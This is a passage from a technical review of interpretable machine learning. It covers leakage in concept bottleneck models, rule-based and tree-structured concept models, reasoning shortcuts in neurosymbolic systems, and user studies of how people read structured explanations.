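| Mammals and other animals | 85 | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Mammals and other animals | 9 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The strict bottleneck loses almost nothing with the full lists and 17 to 24 points with the short ones. But the full lists are unusually favourable because every member of a species has the same labels.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra variables supply the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers that f gives when all the concepts are set to their correct values.

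He tested the idea on birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed variables. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra variables. Its concept scores were almost as accurate as the bottleneck's, and correcting them improved its answers more. He also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two ordinary bottlenecks with different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

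This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the names explain its answer. Comparing the top five weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and the unnamed variables must matter a great deal if they add 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, and replies that a leak-free model with the same short list of concepts can't fully explain the task either. That is true, but the leak-free model's scores and weights still include everything f used to reach its answer, right or wrong, while the leaky model's concepts leave some of it out.

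Another of his experiments shows that correcting a concept can improve a network's answers even when the network's own values for that concept are unreliable. He assigned 22 neurons in an ordinary network to the concepts and applied only the new penalty, without training the neurons to predict those concepts. Setting the neurons to the correct values improved the network's answers. Without this correction, the neurons matched their concepts only moderately well, scoring 81% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and the trained bottlenecks reached 94%.

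Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the defence more severely in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Users rarely correct every concept, so they studied what happens when only some are corrected. They proved that these partial corrections can do any amount of harm even if one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other holds as closely as you like.

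This harm can occur because f can learn to compensate for g's mistakes. Suppose g misses the crest whenever a bird faces the camera, and an unnamed variable records the bird's pose. f could then learn to reverse the crest score in those photographs. If a user corrects "crest" from 0 to 1, f reverses the corrected score too and treats the bird as having no crest, so an answer that was right becomes wrong.

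To see how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

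These percentages make the harm sound worse than it was on average. With the first penalty alone, the largest rise in average error was typically about 0.005, and adding the second penalty reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still have done serious damage on a few of them, which would matter to a doctor correcting one finding on one scan.

### Letting corrections spread

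When the user corrected "crest" in the cardinal example, "black wings" stayed at 0.6. A person would have reconsidered that score, since a red bird with a crest probably isn't a tanager. Some newer models include relations between concepts, so one correction can change other scores.

The simplest relation is a learned covariance, a number that expresses how two scores tend to vary together. Marcou and colleagues use it to update both the other concepts and the unnamed variables. For two concepts, the rule is

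change in B = (covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × change in A

The model applies this to log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit on which 0.5 becomes 0. Suppose the correction raises "crest" from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 3.04 in log-odds. If the covariance with "black wings" is −0.6 and the variance of "crest" is 1, the log-odds of "black wings" fall by 1.83. Its score drops from 0.6 to 0.19, which corrects that mistake too.

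On the bird task with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised this model's accuracy from 68% to over 90%. This gain depended on training with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty and increased the unnamed variables from 20 to 500, corrections had almost no effect on the answer. The relations are also hard to interpret. A reader can tell from a covariance that two scores move together but not why, and the model computes new covariances for each image.

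### Arranging the concepts in a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) uses a hierarchy that people can read. It groups the classes into a tree by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, and a language model names the branches. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts. For a photograph of a cat, the first list separates animals from vehicles, the next narrows the choice to domesticated animals, and the last separates cats from dogs and horses. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along the path, adjusted by a learned factor for each class. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 at the three steps, the product is 0.68 before the adjustment.

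A flat bottleneck used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" as evidence about the same cat. In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, so they don't help decide between a cat and a dog.

Wang and Paschke tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random dictionary phrases. The flat and tree models had the same total number of concepts.

| Task | Flat, real concepts | Flat, random | Tree, real concepts | Tree, random |
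|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90.9% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 71.0% | 68.5% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Birds (200 species) | 65.1% | 52.2% | 65.7% | 47.1% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 69.9% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 64.9% |

With real concepts, the tree is slightly more accurate than the flat model on all four tasks. It also uses fewer concepts per class, about 7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10 and 109 instead of 358 on birds. Both models are 3 to 7 points less accurate than a linear classifier without a bottleneck. The tree depends more than the flat model on sensible concepts, but on TinyImageNet it keeps over 90% of its accuracy with random ones.

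The tree leaks less mainly because each branching point uses few concepts. The calculation at each point is linear, so it has the weakness Tapli and colleagues identified. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random concepts as the flat model had in total, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. A flat bottleneck with far fewer concepts would also leak less, but it would have to use the same few for every class.

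The tree's edges represent is-a relations between classes, not part-of relations such as the one between a wing and a bird. Their labels can also be wrong. One published path for a belted kingfisher starts with "Songbirds & Passerines", but kingfishers are neither. The concepts active along the path include "vocal sac", a feature of frogs, and "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph doesn't have. The published tests don't include corrections by users, so it isn't known whether the tree makes corrections more effective.

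### Rules between concepts

The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, or H-CMR, comes closest to a graph that the model reasons with. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, designed it to learn logical rules such as

black throat ← not yellow throat

Each rule adds edges to a graph, here from "yellow throat" to "black throat". The model learns a ranking of the concepts and lets a rule use only concepts that rank higher than the concept it predicts, so the graph can't contain loops. A neural network predicts the concepts at the start of the graph directly from the image. For every other concept, a second network selects one of several stored rules. The model then rounds the concepts it has already predicted to 0 or 1 and applies the rule to them. This rounding would remove the difference between 0.55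 and 0.95 in the striped example.

H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as its competitors. Correcting a concept can change its other predictions by changing which rule the network selects, what that rule concludes, or both. When Debot and colleagues corrected concepts in the order of the graph, H-CMR's other predictions improved far more than those of a model that treats concepts separately. When they corrected concepts in random order on the bird data, H-CMR still did better than that model but worse than a model with learned covariances, so corrections can spread without readable rules.

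Some of the learned rules make sense, such as the rule that a 5 and a 2 add up to 7. Others reflect correlations in the dataset, such as "hooves ← long neck", which would wrongly predict that an ostrich has hooves. The edges show which concepts the model uses to predict others. They don't represent part-of relations or causes, and Debot and colleagues say the model isn't meant to learn causes.

A more serious problem appears in their proof that H-CMR can match the accuracy of any neural network, whatever its concepts are. Suppose the memory contains these two rules:

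- black throat ← yellow throat
- black throat ← not yellow throat

If the throat isn't yellow, selecting the first rule makes "black throat" false and selecting the second makes it true. The selecting network can therefore produce either answer. The user sees a valid rule correctly applied, but the choice of rule determined the answer, and the network that makes this choice also receives a dense vector computed from the image. The graph networks that signalled their answer by highlighting a green or violet node worked the same way.

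The proof shows that H-CMR can work this way, but doesn't show that it usually does. Training favours rules that resemble the examples, which should make arbitrary pairs less common, and anyone can search the stored rules for contradictions. Software can also check whether the rules guarantee, for instance, that the model never predicts black wings and white wings together. But Debot and colleagues did not measure leakage or how often the choice of rule determined the answer.

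People can also write some of the rules. For a task with pairs of handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that define 18 of the concepts in terms of ten others. The model then stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels, because an error in one of the 18 could be used to correct the concepts it was built from. But the ten concepts then get part of their meaning from the rules instead of from labels, which makes reasoning shortcuts possible.

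## Do neurosymbolic systems give trustworthy explanations?

H-CMR learns most of its own rules, but many neurosymbolic systems use rules that people wrote in advance. In these systems, a neural network turns the input into symbols, such as "pedestrian", and a rule engine computes the answer from them. Unlike a concept bottleneck's predictor, fixed rules can't adapt to exploit leakage. But researchers usually train the network only on correct final answers, and it can often produce those answers using symbols that don't mean what their names suggest.

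### Adding two handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, described a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules and probabilities. In their first task, the system takes two images of handwritten digits and has to output their sum. The program needs one rule: if the first image shows the digit A and the second shows the digit B, the answer is A + B. A neural network processes each image separately and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits.

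Suppose it gives these made-up probabilities:

- first image: 0.05 for 0, 0.80 for 1, 0.10 for 2 and 0.05 for 7
- second image: 0.10 for 1, 0.70 for 2 and 0.20 for 3

Four pairs of digits add up to 3. The rule engine multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds the results.

| Pair | First image | Second image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 + 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
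| 2 + 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.58. The next likeliest sum is 4, at 0.23, so the system answers 3.

A user can see from the table that the sum is 3 because the first image shows a 1 and the second shows a 2. That pair accounts for 97% of the total. The user can also correct a symbol, as in a concept bottleneck. Setting the second image's symbol to 3 changes the answer to 4, with a probability of 0.80.

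This explanation doesn't show why the network assigned 0.80 to the first image being a 1. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but leave the network's part to be explained by post-hoc methods.

The training data give the sum for each pair of images but not the individual digits. If the correct sum is 3, a small rise in the probability that the first image is a 1 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.70 times as much, because the network gives the second image a 0.70 probability of being a 2. The corresponding figures for classifying the first image as a 0 or a 2 are 0.20 and 0.10, so training mostly pushes the network towards a 1, which is correct here. But this depends on how the network already classifies the second image. If it had been classifying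 2s as 1s, the same sum would have pushed it to classify the 1 as a 2.

In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiment, the system learned faster and scored higher than a convolutional network that predicted the sum directly from the two images. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program, while the convolutional network couldn't handle numbers of a different length.

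### Rules learned from scene graphs

The addition program has no part-of or next-to edges. Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, learned rules from graphs that do. They used Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with scene graphs, and asked their system, NLIL, to name an object from the labels of the things around it and its relations to them. One of the learned rules was:

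car(X) ← wheel(Y) and of(Y, X) and window(Z) and of(Z, X)

In words, X is a car if it has a wheel and a window. Yang's post about the work, *Working towards explainable and data-efficient machine learning models via symbolic reasoning*, gives the further example that a building is something that has a roof.

The test covered 150 kinds of object. One competitor was a classifier that used dense visual features, and the other guessed the most common kind of object for the given relation.

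| Method | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| NLIL's rules | 51% | 52% |
| Dense visual features | 53% | 81% |
| Commonest object | 40% | 44% |

Yang describes the rules as comparable in accuracy to deep learning models, which is fair for the first guess. With five guesses, the dense classifier was far more accurate, perhaps because an object that fails a rule gets no partial credit. The visual features also came from an object detector of that period, so the near-tie on the first guess is a result for 2019 systems.

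The dense classifier worked from visual features of the object itself, while the rules worked from a graph in which the wheel and the window were already labeled. The experiment is good evidence that part-of edges carry much of the information needed to name an object, but it doesn't test whether a system can find the parts.

NLIL used its explicit rules to make predictions on test images, so the rules are faithful, and a reader can see which ones are bad. Yang and Song's list of low-accuracy rules includes one that classifies anything that isn't a tree as a bush and another that classifies something as a bus if no shirt is wearing it.

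*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) reports a clearer advantage on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, where the task was to recognise patterns such as two shapes close together. Its system learned rules that classified every test picture correctly for four patterns, while a convolutional network scored between 50% and 55%. An ordinary network that used an object detector scored between 73% and 99%, so separating the objects closed much of the gap even without rules.

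### A red light that isn't there

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on reasoning shortcuts. Its main example is a car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers train its network on camera images labelled only "stop" or "go".

One network might learn the symbols "red light" and "pedestrian" correctly, while another activates "red light" for both and never activates "pedestrian". Both networks always lead to the same decisions in a car, which must stop in either case. But if engineers reuse them in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the second network could cause it to drive into someone.

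| On the road | Correct symbols | Shortcut symbols | Car, either network | Ambulance, correct network | Ambulance, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | go | go | go |
| red light | red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| both | both | red light | stop | stop | **go** |

The ambulance with the shortcut network drives at pedestrians. The car with the same network stops for them, but its explanation gives a red light as the reason. The explanation is easy to read, and the reasoning engine did compute "stop" from the red-light symbol, but the network had wrongly applied that symbol to the pedestrians.

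Better data of the same kind wouldn't help. The rule is correct, and both networks would score perfectly even on an error-free training set that included every combination of pedestrians and lights. Formal verification would miss the problem too. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is active, but the proof would be worthless because that symbol is never active.

Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is accurate answers that obey the rules, but that they damage explanations and any later use of the symbols. They cite many cases in which standard training produced shortcuts on research benchmarks, but they say it is hard to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications.

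Marra and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system receives images of three digits and is trained only to make the first two add up to the third. The third digit is not labelled. The network can satisfy the rule by classifying every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Given images of 3, 4 and 7, its explanation would be 0 + 0 = 0, which is correct arithmetic but misidentifies all three digits. The usual version of the task rules this out by providing the sum, 7, as a label.

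### When correct answers are enough

Marconato and colleagues explain how to count the shortcuts that a task allows. A shortcut mislabels some scenes but leaves every answer unchanged. In the car example, three of the four scenes mean "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the network can describe each of those scenes in any of the three ways, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of descriptions give the right answers. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts. M scenes with the same answer multiply the count by M to the power M, so five such scenes would multiply it by 3,125.

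The number of shortcuts falls if the network has less freedom. Suppose the input is a pair of bits and the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads the two bits together has 15 shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately, it has only one, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The answer is still correct because two reversed bits differ exactly when the original bits do.

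This is also why it matters that the digit network processes one image at a time. A network that received both could compute the sum by itself and then output any two digits with that sum. The rule engine would add them correctly, but the digits, like the green and violet nodes in the graph networks, would encode an answer the network had already computed.

The review's central theorem is about identifiability, which is whether correct answers are enough to determine what the symbols mean. If the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that reproduces the training answers perfectly has learned the right symbols for the inputs it trained on. The theorem assumes unlimited data and correct rules. It also assumes that each image determines its symbols, that the symbols determine the answer, and that the engine doesn't reward a network for spreading probability across sets of symbols that lead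 to different answers. DeepProbLog's engine meets the last condition. When the count isn't zero, more examples of the same kind can't separate the right symbols from the wrong ones.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" in the car's rule leaves the rule unchanged, so a network can't learn from the rule alone which symbol is which.

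Their first example uses the digits 0 to 3 and two facts: the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, and so do the 1 and the 2. If each digit must get a different label, eight labellings fit. One can swap the labels within either pair, and one can also exchange the two pairs. Telling the system which digit is the 1 leaves two labellings, because the 0 and the 3 can still trade places. (Takemura and colleagues say that it leaves four, which is right only if two digits may share a label.)

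Requiring each digit to have a different label can rule out wrong labellings. Another of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the correct labelling meets this requirement and fits the sums. If digits can share a label, the network could also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6.

A task can have shortcuts even when swapping any two labels would break its rule. For example, the rule might be that across three images, each number is one more than the last, with 0 coming after 2. The labels 0, 1, 2 fit, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Takemura and colleagues prove that the absence of swaps that satisfy the rule is necessary but not sufficient for a task to be free of shortcuts.

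A logic solver can list every labelling that the constraints allow, and engineers could run it before training anything. If there is more than one labelling, a second program adds constraints until only the intended one is left. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The check also covers only the constraints, so engineers can't use it to find out whether a particular trained network took an available shortcut.

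### Breaking the symmetry

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, as in a concept bottleneck, but labelling every image takes a lot of work. Another is to train the network on a second task with different rules. If the network in the driving example had to make the right decisions for both the car and the ambulance, the number of shortcuts would fall from 26 to three. All three would confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light, because no other pair of scenes has matching answers under both sets of rules.

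Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, needed only a few labelled images. Their network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of the labelled examples of a concept becomes its prototype. The probability of a concept depends on the squared distance d from the new image to its prototype:

probability = e^(−d) ÷ (sum of e^(−d) over all the competing concepts)

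If the only candidates are "4" and "9", an image with a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9" gets a probability of 0.88 for "4" and 0.12 for "9". Training on the rules then adjusts the vectors using both the rules and the distances to the prototypes. In an ordinary neurosymbolic system, the network has no such prototypes to compare unlabelled images with.

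They tested the method on three tasks. MNIST-EvenOdd is digit addition with only some combinations of digits, Kand-Logic uses patterns of coloured shapes, and BDD-OIA uses real driving scenes. For the first two, they labelled one image per concept. The scores below are DeepProbLog's F1 scores for how well the symbols match the true concepts. Both missed and false detections lower an F1 score.

| Task | No labelled concepts | Labelled examples, no prototypes | Labelled examples and prototypes |
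|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The middle column gives results for networks that Andolfi and Giunchiglia first trained on the labelled images. In the first two tasks, this training also included more than 150 altered copies. Nearly all of the improvement on Kand-Logic comes from the examples rather than the prototypes, but the prototypes make a large difference on MNIST-EvenOdd.

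The driving result is much weaker. Even after the researchers labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, the symbols were still mostly wrong, with a score of 16%. The gain of 8 points is also smaller than the reported spread of 15 points around the score. The network merged fewer different concepts into one, which is some progress, but its explanations are still too inaccurate to rely on in a car.

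Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that prototypes reduce the number of possible shortcuts. The proof assumes that the rules are correct, that an image determines its concepts, and that all images of one concept lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits may come close to meeting the last assumption, but pedestrians vary far more in appearance, which may be one reason for the poor driving result.

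The method depends on having an example of every concept. When the researchers left one concept in Kand-Logic without an example, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65%, and when they left two without examples, it fell to 42%. For a concept without examples, the method places the prototype at random near the average of the known prototypes, so it has to rely on the rules to determine what the concept means.

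Older remedies worked less reliably. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not, on its own, raise DeepProbLog's score on MNIST-EvenOdd above 7%. Neither did encouraging it to use a wide range of symbols, nor labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set. Combining the last two gave 96%, as good as prototypes but with many more labels. The same combination reached only 31% for a system that uses the rules as a training penalty.

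Engineers can also accept that shortcuts exist and warn the user about them. To do this, they train several networks that fit the answers equally well but use different symbols, and then average their outputs. Suppose there are two networks, and when a pedestrian appears, one activates "pedestrian" and the other activates "red light". Both output "stop", so the averaged decision is certain, but each symbol gets a probability of only 0.5. A user can trust the decision and see that the reason is in doubt. This works only if the networks activate different symbols, because if they shared a shortcut, the average would give the wrong symbol high confidence.

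### What exact reasoning costs

The digit example had only four pairs to add up. The driving task has 21 yes-or-no symbols, which gives 2²¹ possible combinations, or about 2.1 million, and each extra symbol doubles the total. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. But the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and exact inference is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

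Some workarounds leave the explanation intact. An engine can stop early once it has good enough bounds on the probability. In the addition example, the pair 1 + 2 alone has a probability of 0.56. An engine that had examined only that pair could already answer 3, because all the other sums have a combined probability of at most 0.44.

Other workarounds reduce computation by giving up part of what made the system readable. Semantic loss applies the rules only during training, by penalizing outputs that break them. The trained network then predicts the answer directly, which is fast, but its answers can break the rules and there is no chain of reasoning to inspect. Another method trains a second neural network to approximate the rule engine's results. Any derivation shown with such a result would be a post-hoc explanation.

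In a paper that came out of a 2026 workshop, Marra and colleagues say that neurosymbolic systems can typically count as interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. The first condition resembles readability, and the second is label accuracy. The digit adder can meet both conditions, but the car with the shortcut network fails the second, however short its derivations are.

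*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used rules, programs or other symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. It found that researchers evaluated the systems' explanations inconsistently and seldom tested them with people.

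## Do structured explanations help people?

Researchers have run experiments with people on other structured explanations, including rule lists, simple formulas, concept bottlenecks and graphs. The experiments measure whether people like an explanation, whether they understand it well enough to work out what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions with it. An explanation that does well on one of these measures often doesn't do well on the others.

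The source of the explanation matters too. In some experiments people saw the concepts or rules that the model computed with, while in others they saw a display that a person or another model had made. Experiments of the second kind can show how well people read graphs, but not whether a graph-based model is easier to understand than a dense one.

### How much people can take in

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much extra work each addition to an explanation makes for the reader. They recruited 600 people online and told them that a machine had learned which foods, or which medicines, suited various aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Participants read a short list of rules (for example, a sad alien wants vegetables and either candy or spices), then checked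 whether a recommendation followed from them.

The analysis covered the 452 people who passed the practice questions. It estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more newly defined concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| One more term in the conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 |
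| Concepts written out in place instead of defined separately | −15.3 | −11.8 |

Accuracy changed much less than time, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. People also gave longer explanations lower ratings.

The last row surprised Narayanan and colleagues, who had expected separate definitions to save time. The result is also some evidence against part-whole graphs, which rely on intermediate nodes, such as the door between the handle and the car. But the concepts in the experiment were arbitrary (one rule defined "windy" as an alien coughing or checking the news), whereas people already know what a door is. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to two more tasks, predicting the answer and judging whether a change to the input would make a suggested answer right or wrong. New concepts again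 affected people more than repeated terms did. The researchers wrote the explanations in the 2018 experiments themselves, so those results are about how people read explanations, not about any model.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) puts the upper limit for an explanation at 32 named concepts, based on studies with people. The methods it reviewed used between 112 and 1,197. HNet's 50-edge components would also exceed the limit if an edge takes as much effort to read as a concept.

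One way to stay within such limits is to leave out whatever doesn't affect the answer. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways to do this with a program that classifies imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, that condition never affects the answer, so "removal" deletes it. Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so "clustering" merges them into "water or mud".

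The final sample was 99 people, although the reported group sizes add up to 97. For each kind of plant, participants studied two explained examples and then classified six new ones without help. Those whose explanations used clustering were more accurate than those with the full explanation, whether or not removal was used as well (p = 0.016 and 0.009). People whose explanations used both methods were also faster (p = 0.018). Removal alone didn't significantly improve speed or accuracy. Confidence and ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

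I'd treat the accuracy result as promising rather than settled.

The groups ranged from 15 to 44 people, and the overall effect of the four versions on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). Unlike in most of these experiments, the explanations came from the program's own rules. But a shortened rule holds only for the cases used to shorten it. A flower without spiky leaves could satisfy the short version and fail the original, so shortening a rule makes the explanation easier to read but somewhat less faithful.

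### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can follow a model's calculation notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with advice from a linear formula. Some people saw the formula's coefficients, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight, but the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the formula was presented.

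People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. They didn't follow that output more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box did, although they would have done better by following it.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who were shown the coefficients could have noticed this, but in the first experiment they corrected the estimate less than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

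Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. This suggests that people had been studying the formula instead of the apartment. The coefficients described the whole model, correctly labelled and, in the two-feature version, easy to read. They helped people predict the model's output, but didn't help them catch its worst mistake.

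Explanations can also make people too trusting. *HIVE* (2021) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers, including the part prototypes of ProtoPNet, and found that people generally believed a prediction was correct once they had an explanation for it. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models reach an answer. It also criticises the detailed ratings, because people differ widely in how they score vague ideas. These objections make the test weaker evidence about prototypes, but they matter less to the finding about trust, since a developer could easily simplify a display in the same way.

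### Advice from a concept bottleneck

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on a neural network's own named concepts. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. Each bottleneck had only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

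One group worked unaided, and another saw the model's label. A third group saw the label and the concepts the model had detected. The fourth group could switch those concepts on or off and watch the prediction change.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

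A person who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so people could have gotten most of the benefit without any explanation. On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than without help, and there were no significant differences among the three. On birds, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. The direct comparisons between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant either, so these results don't show that concepts help more than labels.

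The concepts may have helped some people resist bad advice. When the model misclassified an email, people shown fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those shown only the label (p = 0.047). The apartment-price study found the opposite. But the email result is close to the threshold for significance, and the bird study found no significant difference of this kind.

People mostly used the controls sensibly. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. Accuracy was 88% on birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% on the rest. In the email study, the figures were 82% and 83%, so changing concepts made no difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. People can agree more easily on whether a bird has a striped chest than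 on an email's tone. But the studies differed in both task difficulty and how easy the concepts were to identify, so we can't tell which explains the results.

About a third of the people with adjustable concepts never changed one. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The overall figures imply that the 30 people who ignored the controls scored about 77%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the label-only group probably contained similar people who couldn't be identified and excluded, since they had no controls to ignore. Bogani and colleagues reasonably reply that motivation is unlikely to explain everything, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. But motivation could matter more with unfamiliar sparrows. An experiment that required some people to use the controls would help to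 settle this.

The bird study also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and most of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who stayed in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was.

Using the controls didn't make people trust the model more. In both studies, people who used them agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating was 4 out of 7 for birds, compared with 5 for the label-only group, and 3.5 compared with 4 for emails. The other seven questions about trust showed no significant differences. Slightly lower trust may be appropriate when a model is wrong a fifth of the time.

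These conditions favoured the concept bottleneck. The researchers trained its two parts independently, which limits leakage. They also chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. A model with 112 concepts and labels assigned by species would give users much more to read and more reason to doubt it.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had earlier found that people also use such controls to explore. When the model was accurate, lay people adjusted concepts mostly to see what would happen, rather than to correct errors. Dermatology experts split their changes almost evenly between exploring and correcting, and made fewer changes as the session went on. They may have learned how the model behaved, although Furby and colleagues couldn't entirely rule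 out a loss of interest. The lay study had only 13 people per group, and neither study had an unaided group, so they are better evidence of how people use the controls than of whether the controls help.

### The same argument as text and as a graph

A concept bottleneck displays its concepts as a list. To find out what a graph adds, researchers have to present the same content with and without one. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with arguments written by a language model. In the graph version, the nodes were premises and conclusions, and the edges showed which statements supported or opposed others. The text version gave the same content under headings and bullet points.

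The 204 participants worked on either verbal or visual problems. One verbal task was to work out from a timetable when somebody could have visited a park. In the visual problems, participants completed patterns of shapes. They answered each question, read an argument for one of the answers, and then gave a final answer. Five of the 15 arguments supported a wrong answer, so participants had to decide when to be persuaded. Matching trust to whether the advice is right is called trust calibration.

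The table gives the effect of seeing a graph instead of text. The first three rows are in percentage points and the others in rating points.

| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument | −14 | not significant |
| Rejected a correct argument | not significant | +19 |
| Replaced a wrong argument's answer with the right one | +13 | −23 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
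| Mental effort reported | +0.53 | +0.94 |

Graphs helped people reject bad arguments in verbal problems, but people found them less satisfying than text. In visual problems, graphs made decisions worse, yet people found them more satisfying, engaging and helpful. In both cases, a developer who chose the format users preferred would have chosen the less effective one.

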